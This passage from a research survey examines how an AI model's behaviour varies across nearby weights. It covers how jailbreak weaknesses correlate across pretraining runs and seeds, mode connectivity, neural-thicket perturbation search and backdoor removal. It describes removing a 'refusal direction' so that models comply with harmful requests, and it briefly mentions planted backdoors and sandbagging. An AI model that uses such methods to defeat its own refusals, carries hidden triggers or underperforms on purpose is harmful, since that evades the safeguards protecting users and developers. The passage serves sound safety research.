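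One reason for caution is that the judge often mistook refusals for compliance. It counted 53% of answers as compliant, which the researchers corrected to about 28% after checking a sample by hand. Two models from the same run write similar answers, so the judge could make the same mistake on both, which would make them look more alike than they are. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The gap was 0.156 by their labels and 0.203 by the judge's, both without the correction for sampling noise. The hand-labeled gap is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294, but it supports a real difference.

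Second, the study covers only small models and one method of post-training. Replacing the safety data with other public safety data changed the gap only from 0.175 to 0.178. It is unknown whether the gap is as large in much larger models.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the base models twice more with the same seed, bit-for-bit identical initial weights, and the same data order. But graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors can differ between runs. In a separate check, two such runs differed by about 2.5 millionths of the size of the weights after one training step, and by about 2% by step 100.

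After post-training, models from these same-seed runs had a corrected correlation of 0.844. On the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared one run. Repeating the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap. In two further runs, the researchers kept only the initial weights or only the data order, and neither made a detectable difference.

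A developer who loses a base model therefore can't reproduce its weak spots by rerunning the same code. A new pretraining run may also need its own search for jailbreaks, even if the data and safety training stay the same.

### How often a model breaks, and on which prompts

The data recipe mattered much more for how often jailbreaks succeeded overall. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the average success rate across the 150 models, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Still, one model per recipe is a weak basis for comparing recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using a single model from each, the order was the opposite of that from the full set of models in 23.4% of cases.

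The seed can have a large effect on the overall rate. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on everyday instructions with safety-related questions removed, using five seeds per setting. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-weight Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of them, depending on the seed.

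Part of that spread comes from randomness in how the model words its answers. For a score near 0.78 on 440 requests, this randomness alone gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, so five tests of one model would typically span less than 0.05. The seed probably explains much of the rest. Fine-tuning also weakened refusal under every seed, as discussed in a later section.

A spread of nine points is compatible with the correlation of 0.984 between models from one pretraining run, because correlation doesn't measure differences in overall level. Suppose one model answers three jailbreaks 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and another answers them 29%, 59% and 89% of the time. Their correlation is exactly 1, although the second model answers every jailbreak nine points more often.

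Chang and colleagues saw both effects in a side experiment with a different model, OLMo 2 1B. Three versions that differed only in the seed of the last training stage refused 52.9%, 48.1% and 46.6% of the prompts in one jailbreak benchmark. Yet the corrected correlation across prompts between versions with different seeds was 0.981 to 0.989.

The seed also affects some safety measures more than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds of the same safety training on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between the seeds, while the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests differed by up to 8.0 points. A single run can therefore give a misleading estimate of wrongful refusals even if its estimate of unsafe answers is fairly stable.

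### How far apart are the copies?

These differences bear on a model's neighborhood only if the copies are close to each other. Chang and colleagues measured the distances for the data recipe that they studied in most detail:

| What the two models share | Distance between their weights | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and post-training seed | 9.0 | 0.9999 |
| Base model only | 34.6 | 0.985 |
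| Data recipe and pretraining seed, different runs | 1.32–1.34 times the size of the weights | 0.844 |
| Data recipe only | 1.42 times the size of the weights | 0.814 |

The top two distances are absolute distances between finished models. The bottom two are distances between base models before post-training, relative to the length of one model's weight vector. The experiment on OLMo 2 1B measured both kinds of distance in the same units. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model with different seeds were 42.6 apart, while two from different base models were 4,955 apart, more than a hundred times as far.

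A relative distance of 1.42 is about the square root of 2, the distance between the tips of two perpendicular arrows of length 1. In a space with a billion dimensions, two random arrows are almost always close to perpendicular. By this measure, two pretraining runs on the same data end up as far apart as if they were unrelated. Runs from the same seed were about 94% as far apart.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar case among the public Pythia models with 160 million weights. Three models that supposedly began from different initial weights turned out to be perturbed reproductions of the original run. Even so, by the end of training they were about as far from the original as models trained on the same data in a different order.

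*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) finds the same contrast in image models. Those fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are closer together in weight space and make more similar mistakes than those trained from random initial weights. *Model Stock* (2024) finds that models fine-tuned with different seeds end up at nearly the same distance from their shared starting point, with nearly the same angle between any two.

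Part of the distance between two pretraining runs may come only from the order of their neurons. Chang and colleagues found a sign of this. For each model, they computed a refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction made the model comply with harmful requests far more often.

They then removed the direction found in another model instead. When both models came from the same base model, the effect was on average as strong as with the model's own direction. A direction from a different pretraining run had almost no effect until they rotated it to match the second model's internal coordinates, which gave it about 90% of the full effect. Separate runs seem to learn a similar mechanism for refusal but store it in different coordinates. The resulting models are still not reordered copies of one network, since different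 jailbreaks work on them.

The large differences between pretraining runs show that the training data don't determine much of a model's behavior, but these models aren't close together in weight space. Models that share a base model are better evidence about neighborhoods. In Chang and colleagues' study, such models had almost the same weaknesses, with modest differences in how often they failed. But close agreement between two seeds doesn't rule out a nearby model that behaves much worse and that a deliberate search would find.

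The 100 BERT models also shared their pretrained weights, yet their accuracy on some HANS sentences ranged from 0% to 66%. One likely reason is that MNLI contains few examples that rule out the word-matching shortcut, whereas Chang and colleagues' models all trained on many examples of refusal, including refusals of jailbreaks. It is less clear how close the BERT models are to one another, because McCoy and colleagues reported no distances. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) finds that BERT models fine-tuned in this way form separate clusters in weight space, and that a model's cluster partly predicts its HANS score.

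## Do low-loss paths join models that behave differently?

Two separately trained models can be far apart in weight space and still be joined by a path along which the weights change gradually and the loss stays low. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a mode is a trained setting of the weights with low loss. If the two models behave differently on untested inputs, the behavior must change somewhere along the path even though the loss barely does.

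### Barriers on the straight line

The simplest path between models A and B is the straight line θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α running from 0 to 1. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

barrier = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − ((1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B))]

A barrier can arise in a network with two neurons, f(x) = a₁ReLU(b₁x) + a₂ReLU(b₂x), trained with squared error on the input 1 with target 1. With the weights in the order (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂), model A is (1, 1, 0, 0), which uses only the first neuron, and model B is (0, 0, 1, 1), which uses only the second. Both fit the target exactly. Halfway between them, every weight is 0.5, so the output is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The curved path (cos t, cos t, sin t, sin t), with t going from 0 to 90 degrees, avoids this barrier because the output is always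 cos²t + sin²t = 1. This path is only 11% longer than the straight line.

In this example, A and B compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so a barrier in the raw weights doesn't prove that two models behave differently.

### How to find a curved path

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, look for a path of the form

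φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B

This is a Bézier curve, which starts at θ_A, bends toward θ_M and ends at θ_B. The two trained models stay fixed, and training adjusts only θ_M, a third full set of weights. Each step picks a random t, builds the network at that point of the curve, measures its loss on a batch of data, and changes θ_M to reduce it. The method worked for several image classifiers on CIFAR-10:

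| Network | Test error at the ends | Worst test error on the straight line | Worst test error on the curve | Length of the curve, relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6.9–7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 1.55 |
| ResNet-158 | 5.6–5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 2.13 |
| Wide ResNet | 4.5–4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.83 |

Guessing among ten classes would give an error of 90%. Garipov and colleagues also joined two small language models, which each had a test perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, of about 79. Perplexity rose to 616 on the straight line between them but only to 84 on the curve.

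Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths with a method from chemistry. They place a row of intermediate weight settings along the straight line, then repeatedly move each one downhill, at right angles to the path. Where the loss between two neighbors is still too high, they insert another setting. Finding one path takes about as much computation as training the network once. The loss along the paths was essentially flat on training and test data, though the test error rose slightly.

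The models at the two ends of a low-loss path make different mistakes. In the experiments by Draxler and colleagues, the sets of images that two residual or densely connected networks misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues tested the models in between by averaging the predictions of 50 networks spaced along one path, which helps only if the predictions differ. On CIFAR-100, this average had an error of 21.0%, compared with 22.0% for averaging only the two ends and 21.0% for averaging three independently trained networks. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) compares predictions directly and also finds that they differ between networks along a low-loss path.

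### When the straight line is enough

Models that share their early training can often be joined by a straight low-loss path. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) tests for this by copying a network partway through training, training the two copies on differently ordered data, and measuring the loss barrier between the results. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) reports that sharing about the first 10% of training is usually enough to make the barrier negligible.

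Researchers have compared training to two hikers descending a foggy mountain. If the hikers part near the top, they may come down on opposite sides, but if they part later, only a low ridge separates them. In experiments with a small image classifier, copies that split at the very start had a wide ridge of high error between them throughout training. Copies that split after one or two passes through the data had a lower ridge, and copies that split after 15 passes had almost none. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, an invited ICML talk on the same picture, is intended to define these ridges mathematically as restricted local maxima of the loss.

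Singh and colleagues also estimate the height of the barrier. If d is the difference between the two models' weights and the Hessian H is similar at both ends, then at the midpoint

barrier ≈ ⅛ dᵀHd

The barrier therefore grows with the square of the distance, so with the same curvature, two models a tenth as far apart would have a barrier a hundredth as high. This helps explain why models fine-tuned from one parent, which usually stay close together, often have no barrier between them. The estimates were roughly right even for models some distance apart, where a second-order formula could easily fail.

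Models with no shared training can be separated by a loss barrier partly because their neurons are in different orders. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) removed the barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 by reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other's. They argue that after such matching, the loss landscape often contains nearly a single basin, but they also give a counterexample.

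### A box that gives away the label

Networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar solutions, so the paths above might join only models that solve the task in the same way. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tested models that solve it in different ways. They added a 3 × 3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that depended on the label, so the box alone was enough to predict the label. They trained one ResNet-18 on these photographs and another on photographs without boxes. The first learned to classify photographs by the box, and the second by the object.

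They then tested both models, and the models on paths between them, on four kinds of images: with the box in the right place, with no box, with the box in a random place, and with the right box on a photograph of something else. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same kinds of change to the images leave their loss unaffected. Moving the box greatly reduced the first model's accuracy but made no difference to the second model, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar.

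Curved low-loss paths joined models that rely on the box to models that recognize the object, whether the researchers used images with or without boxes to find the path. Straight lines between the models crossed a region of high loss, even after neuron matching. Along a curved path, accuracy stayed high on the data used to find it, but the models' behavior on the altered images changed. The low-loss region for the boxed images therefore contains both kinds of model and a continuous series of models in between.

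Lubana and colleagues also state that with enough weights, some low-loss path always exists between two such models. One way to see why is to imagine a network wide enough to hold models A and B side by side, with the output

f(x) = (1 − s)·f_A(x) + s·f_B(x)

If A and B both output the target on every training input, so does the mixture for any s. On a new input where A outputs 0 and B outputs 1, the mixture's output moves gradually from 0 to 1 as s increases.

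### What a barrier implies

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if there is a loss barrier on the straight line between two low-loss models, even after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order, the models use different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones.

The converse does not follow, because models with different mechanisms may have no barrier between them. In the two-weight model from the first section, for example, changing only w₂ keeps the training loss at zero but changes the output on untested inputs. The side-by-side network is another example if s only scales the final layer's weights, since changing s then moves the weights in a straight line. Lubana and colleagues consider such cases exceptional, and mainly theoretical, among models found by ordinary training. Still, a developer who finds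 no barrier between two versions of a model can't conclude that they behave alike on untested inputs.

The conjecture is also relevant to fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues took models that had learned to use the box and trained them for 100 more passes on images without boxes. With small or medium learning rates (the size of each training step), the models generally stayed linearly connected to the original models and still relied on the box when it was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between them and the original models, and they stopped relying on the box.

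The exception was when the box had predicted the label in every original training image. Even a small learning rate then produced a barrier, because the parent had learned nothing about the objects themselves and fine-tuning had to build a new mechanism.

### Training a model across a barrier

Lubana and colleagues turned this into a method for removing an unwanted mechanism, called connectivity-based fine-tuning. It minimizes the sum of three terms:

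- the usual loss on a small set of clean images, which have no box;
- a barrier term, |1 − L(θ(t))|, where L is the loss on boxed images at a random point on the line between the original weights and the current ones;
- an invariance term, which penalizes differences between the model's average internal activations on boxed and clean images of the same class.

The barrier term is smallest when the loss on the line is 1, so it pushes the weights to a place that a straight low-loss line can't reach from the original model. The invariance term favors places where the box has no influence. In one test, 80% of the original training images had boxes, and the researchers fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images:

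| Method | Accuracy, no box | Accuracy, right box | Accuracy, random box | Answers that follow the box when the photograph is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

All three models look equally good on clean images. Only the altered images show that the first two still rely on the box, while the third follows it no more often than chance. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, where accuracy in the corresponding test was 34.6% without the box and 69.3% with it, so the model still used the box. The method also requires examples with and without the unwanted cue, so a developer can't use it against a mechanism that nobody has noticed.

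### Clusters among BERT models

The BERT models in the previous section had no artificial cue, and all started from the same pretrained weights. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* takes the five that scored best and the five that scored worst on the HANS sentences that test for word matching. The researchers measured the loss on ordinary validation examples along straight lines between these models. The loss stayed low between models in the same group, but rose to a barrier between models from different groups.

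The researchers grouped all the models into two clusters using the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, though they could still use faulty shortcuts based on it. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. A model's position relative to the two clusters predicted its reliance on word overlap far better than the sharpness of its minimum did. But the clusters also scored differently on ordinary examples, so reliance on word overlap isn't the only difference between them.

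The same pattern appeared in models trained to recognize duplicate questions, where a model's cluster predicted how well it handled questions with reordered words. As training continued, runs near the edge of the worse cluster sometimes drifted toward the better one, but runs near the center of either cluster moved deeper into it. Matching the neurons within each attention head didn't connect the clusters, because the best alignment the researchers found left the neurons in place.

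The region around the worse models also contained some better ones. On lines between two models that relied on word overlap, the loss on HANS was substantially lower away from the ends than at them, although accuracy wasn't always higher. So models that behave somewhat differently can have no barrier between them.

### Hidden backdoors and privacy

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by tampering with its training, so that a trigger in the input produces an output the attacker chose. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a small amount of clean data to find a low-loss path between two such models. Both models are accurate on clean images and respond to the trigger, but models along the path can lose most of the backdoor. When only 50 clean images were used to find the path, one CIFAR-10 model on it responded to the trigger 2.5% of the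 time and had 63% accuracy on clean images. Using more clean data improved the accuracy.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied attempts to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. They found that models in the same basin can differ substantially on measures of privacy. So even if a low-loss path connects a model to one that was properly cleaned of the data, the first model may still retain information about it.

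### Rashomon ridges

In 2022, two teams in MATS, a training program for AI alignment researchers, hoped to use connected low-loss regions, which they called Rashomon ridges, to make networks easier to understand. One team wanted to move along a ridge from an ordinary trained network to an equally good one with a simpler structure, such as one with neurons that could be deleted without harm. In the time available, they reproduced a curved path between two image classifiers with about 270,000 weights each and made initial measurements along it.

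Udell, Park and NickyP (2022) proposed in *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge* that all models on a ridge share a "skeleton", the part of the network that performs the essential computation. They reasoned that if every step along the ridge is small and leaves the loss unchanged, the steps can't replace the model's internal mechanisms.

To test this, Udell and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, then penalized large weights and deleted the smallest ones. If this had reduced both networks to the same underlying structure, they should also have behaved alike on other data, such as the handwritten digits the team tested them on. Almost all pairs of outputs had a cosine similarity above 0.6, where 1 means that the outputs point in the same direction, but heavier pruning did not make them more similar. The team concluded that at least one of their premises was wrong. The project lasted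 a week and a half, so it is modest evidence, but it agrees with what Lubana and colleagues later found.

The reasoning also has a gap, which the team raised in a footnote. A model might contain two mechanisms and shift gradually from one to the other. The team doubted this, because a fully optimized model shouldn't have a second mechanism in reserve. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, replied that unused neurons could first change into a different model, which could then smoothly turn on as the original turns off. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron takes over in this way as the first fades out.

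### Is the low-loss region a single piece?

Draxler and colleagues conjectured that all weights with a loss below some low threshold form one connected region. *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a new algorithm for finding paths. The algorithm moves one model slightly toward another, rescales each layer so its weights keep their usual spread, and trains briefly until the loss is low again. It repeats these steps, often handling the layers one at a time. It found paths between independently trained models of three designs, including a small transformer for images.

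*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) adapted the method to a model that generates images and another that matches images to captions. In work on grokking, Tian and colleagues also joined independently trained networks that had fully learned modular addition, and the training loss stayed below 0.0015 along the whole path.

Such experiments can show that particular pairs are connected, but not that the whole region is, and in a very small network it may not be. If f(x) = abx must output 1 on the input 1, then a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both fit exactly, but any continuous path between them passes through a = 0, where the output is 0. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) construct a narrow ReLU network in which two common training algorithms, AdamW and Muon, reach separate pieces of the zero-loss set, and the loss rises along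 every path between them. They also prove that for sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the solutions permitted by either algorithm's constraints form a connected set.

Zhang and colleagues also tested language models, using separately pretrained copies of GPT-2. Low-loss paths joined models trained with the same optimizer as well as AdamW models to Muon models, but straight lines crossed a substantial loss barrier. The researchers did not measure refusal or other safety behavior along these paths.

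Training noise makes a model unlikely to wander along such a path by itself. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that the loss stayed low on paths between image classifiers but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. The path is like a flat-bottomed valley that narrows toward the middle. Suppose the valley runs along y and the loss across it is ½g(y)x². Noise keeps knocking the weights off the valley floor, and the slopes they land on push them toward the wider part, with an average force proportional to

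−T · g′(y)/g(y)

where T is the strength of the noise. When Di Carlo and colleagues started networks partway along a path and let SGD move them only along it, the networks slid back toward an end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. Smaller batches and larger learning rates, which make training noisier, sped up the return. Without the restriction, SGD left the path in other directions.

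### Connected models can be far apart

These paths show that one low-loss region can contain very different behavior. They are much weaker evidence about the neighborhood of a single model, because most of them join models from separate training runs. Two pretraining runs of a language model on the same data can end up about as far apart as unrelated models (see the previous section). Any path between them must be at least that long, and the curves that Garipov and colleagues found for image classifiers were usually 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as the straight line between the models.

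Garipov and colleagues note that predictions start to differ usefully about a tenth of the way along a curve, which they call a relatively small distance. That distance may still be large for fine-tuning. For OLMo 2 1B, a tenth of the distance between models from different base models is over ten times the distance between models fine-tuned from the same base model.

The BERT clusters are more relevant to the question, since those models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and differ in an important behavior. But the same study reports that plain distance between weights separates the models in much the same way as the convexity gap, so models that relied on word overlap tended to be closer to one another than to models that did not. To find out what lies near a particular model, researchers have to start from its weights and change them.

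## Do random changes to the weights uncover new skills?

The simplest way to explore the weights around a trained model is to add random noise to the model's weights and test the result. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that in large language models, many random changes raise the score on a given task. They concluded that task experts are densely packed around the pretrained weights. Other researchers have since reproduced the gains but also obtained similar gains without changing any weights, so the explanation is in dispute.

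### How often does noise raise a score?

Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that noise raises a model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the score on a task, and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 for each weight. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 420, spread thinly over all directions.

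Researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each model and scored them on school word problems (GSM8K), olympiad questions, and Countdown, which requires combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The share of copies that scored at least as well as the original rose with model size, and so did the share that improved by at least 5%. In a count of 500 copies per model, the share that scored at least as well as the original rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

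To first order, small noise is as likely to raise a smooth score as to lower it, so about half of all small random changes should help any model that isn't already at a peak for the task. The shares of 60% and 64% also include ties. The small models probably scored worse because this much noise damaged them, so part of the trend may be that large models tolerate noise better. The density of changes that improve the score by a larger margin is better evidence of experts than a share near one half.

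Gan and Isola explain why training doesn't give a model the best weights for every task. Pretraining lowers the average loss over many kinds of text, and that average can be at its minimum when the loss on each task is not. For example, if a model with one weight w has a loss of (w − 1)² on one task and (w + 1)² on another, the average is lowest at w = 0, where both losses are 1. Moving to w = 0.1 lowers the first loss to 0.81 and raises the second to 1.21, but the average rises only to 1.01. So nearby weights can have almost the same average loss but different losses on individual tasks.

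### Specialists or generalists?

If noise helped on every task at once, the original model would simply be a poor one with a better all-round model nearby. To check this, Gan and Isola tested 500 noisy copies of each model on seven tasks, covering mathematics, programming, stories and chemistry. They ranked the copies on each task and calculated how strongly the rankings for each pair of tasks correlate. Their measure of specialization, spectral discordance, is

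D = 1 − (average correlation between two tasks)

D is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task, and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. D rose with model size, and the copies that gained most on one task tended to lose on others. In a summary for general readers, Gan and Isola therefore compare a large model to a team of hidden specialists.

However, a D near 1 shows only that success on one task doesn't predict success on another. If gains on one task systematically came with losses on others, D would exceed 1, up to a maximum of about 1.17 for seven tasks. Luck also pushes D toward 1, because scores that differ only by chance are uncorrelated. Researchers have to retest the copies on new questions to tell specialists from lucky ones.

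### Thickets in a small model of curves

To find out what produces a thicket, Gan and Isola trained a small network to predict the next value of a curve from the values before it. The network can continue a curve by taking its own predictions as input. They gave it the start of a straight line and compared its continuation with those of 1,000 noisy copies. The result depended on the pretraining:

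- **No pretraining:** small noise barely changed the predictions, and no copy continued the line well. Larger noise changed them more but still didn't produce a good continuation. Gan and Isola call this the needle-in-a-haystack regime.
- **Pretraining on many types of curve,** such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves: the copies continued the line in many different ways, and some followed it much better than the original did. This is the thicket regime.
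- **Pretraining on straight lines only:** the original already continued the line almost perfectly, so noise could not improve it. This is the plateau regime.

A thicket therefore seems to require varied pretraining. In this example, the network has learned several types of curve, and the short opening stretch of a curve can fit more than one of them. Noise in the weights can change which type the network predicts. The best copies may just be selecting a better pattern from those already learned, without any new skill.

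### Sample, select and vote

Gan and Isola turned the finding into a method of improving a model without gradients, which they call RandOpt:

1. Make N copies of the model, usually 5,000, and add different random noise to each. The standard deviation is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on the same 200 training questions.
3. Keep the K copies with the highest scores, usually 50.
4. Put each test question to all K copies and return their most common answer.

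On Countdown, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6%. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, left it at about 10% with the same amount of training computation. Across models and tasks, RandOpt mostly matched or beat these methods. The comparison gives RandOpt an advantage, though, because it combines answers from 50 models, while the other methods use only one. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the other methods reached about 79% when they also used voting, compared with 85.0% for RandOpt.

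Much of the gain comes from the vote. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports that the best single noisy copy of the Llama model scored 10.7% on Countdown, no better than the original. The best copy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 74.4%, up from the original's 64.8%. A vote can be more accurate than any single copy because copies that are right give the same answer, while wrong answers tend to differ. If 6 of 50 copies find the right answer and no wrong answer appears more than five times, the right answer wins the vote.

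Gan and Isola also caution that some of the improvement is only in formatting. The GSM8K checker accepts an answer only if it follows a particular marker. When they applied RandOpt to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 19.0% of the test answers became correct because the format was fixed, and 12.3% because the model solved a problem it had previously got wrong. They found a similar surface effect in an image generator, where selecting among noisy copies could produce a model that favors blue pictures.

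They considered whether noise might instead undo sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability because of how its developer trained it. They think this is unlikely because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public.

### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reran RandOpt with the original code and confirmed that the gains are real. They then looked for the smallest change that would produce them. On Countdown, adding noise to all the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct raised accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to only one block, one of the stacked layers that make up a transformer, gave much of the same gain. Even adding noise to a single component of the first block gave at least 85% of the full gain.

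Next, they left every weight unchanged. Before a language model writes a token, it gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In these experiments, the model always writes the token with the highest score. Dufour and colleagues added a random number to the score of each token:

ℓᵢ = ℓ + σεᵢ

Here ℓ is the list of original scores, εᵢ is the random bias for copy i, and σ sets the size of the bias. Each copy keeps the same bias for every token it writes and every question it answers. One copy might always lean toward "therefore" and another toward "so". The selection and voting steps stayed the same.

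On MATH-500's competition problems, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 63.3% by itself, 74.7% with weight noise and 81.3% with output bias. Both methods used 1,000 candidates and 50 voters. Weight noise reached 80.7% with 5,000 candidates, so it may have scored lower than output bias at 1,000 mostly because the search was shorter.

A broader comparison gave both methods 5,000 candidates and kept the original prompts and limits on answer length. It covered four models and seven tasks. In 22 of the 28 combinations, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. Output bias was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three. The results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct were:

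| Task | Original model | Weight noise | Output bias | Ordinary sampling and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| Ordering the sentences of a story | 64.0% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
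| Classifying chemical reactions | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

For the last column, the unmodified model answered each question 50 times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the most common answer counted as its final one. Voting this way requires no noisy copies or selection, yet it scored close to weight noise on most tasks. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for such a vote on Countdown, which made weight noise look far more effective than ordinary sampling.

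Selection matters more for weaker models, whose random answers are less reliable. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, ordinary sampling with a vote scored 24.9%, weight noise scored 33.2%, and output bias scored 40.4%.

A higher score doesn't always reflect a skill. On a task of sorting chemical reactions into ten classes, both methods raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 6.3% to 31.9%. A model that always named the most common class would also score 31.9%.

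Dufour and colleagues argue that small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the output scores. To first order, weight noise σε shifts the scores by σJε, where J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. The researchers tested how often this formula predicts the new top token when noise changes the top token. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, it was right 89.7% of the time at σ = 0.001, 47.2% at σ = 0.004 and 25.3% at σ = 0.006. So the formula works well for the weakest noise in RandOpt, but probably not at σ = 0.005, which Gan and Isola used to measure solution density.

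Even where the formula works, weight noise may do more than change preferences between words. The matrix J depends on the input, so the same weight noise can shift the scores differently on different questions, whereas the output bias is always the same. Dufour and colleagues accept that there may be useful structure near the pretrained weights, but claim that RandOpt's gains don't require it. They tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest density at 32 billion.

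### Do the selected copies stay better on new questions?

The top scorer among many candidates usually owes part of its score to luck, so it tends to score lower on new questions. When Dufour and colleagues retested the best noisy copy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, its lead over the original fell from 11 points to 2.4. On 200 new questions, a sample of the selected copies averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen copies and 67.7% for the original.

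In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-500. The best of 1,000 noisy copies scored 63.3% on the questions used to select it, compared with 58.0% for the original model. On the test questions, it averaged 39.8%, slightly below the original's 41.0%. A vote among the best 20 copies still reached 53.6%.

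They also tried a more efficient search, which uses the scores of earlier candidates to decide which weights to test next. In one run, it found a copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that scored 34.5% on Countdown test questions, compared with 15.5% for the original. This is good evidence that a much better single model can lie nearby. But ten such runs averaged only 19.7%, and later searches did not find that region again, even within the same 64-dimensional slice of weight space. Searching a few dimensions also had mixed results in Lžičař's *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, beating the best noisy copies in two of four Countdown tests and losing in the other two.

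Similarities among the successful copies are stronger evidence of structure. Zhang and colleagues split the 50 best noisy copies at random into two halves and compared the main directions in which the weights of each half varied. The directions overlapped more than chance would predict in all 25 combinations of model and task. Dufour and colleagues had found no clustering when they compared the copies in pairs, but pairwise comparison could easily miss a shared pattern, because random changes are almost perpendicular to one another whether or not they are useful.

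Zhang and colleagues then merged the successful changes into one model, giving more weight to those that scored well and agreed with the others. This improved the original models by 8.1 points on average, without a vote. On Countdown, the merged Llama model scored 42.3%, up from 10.8%, so a single model near the original can be far better at a task. But the merged change is no longer random, because averaging cancels much of the noise and keeps what the successful copies share. Merging is therefore closer to further training, guided by scores instead of gradients.

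### One push for every question

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer another explanation of why small changes can do so much. They studied LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds a small trained matrix ΔW to each. If z(x) stands for the activations that reach a matrix on input x, LoRA adds ΔW z(x) to the result. With μ as the average activation over many inputs, this splits into two parts:

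ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

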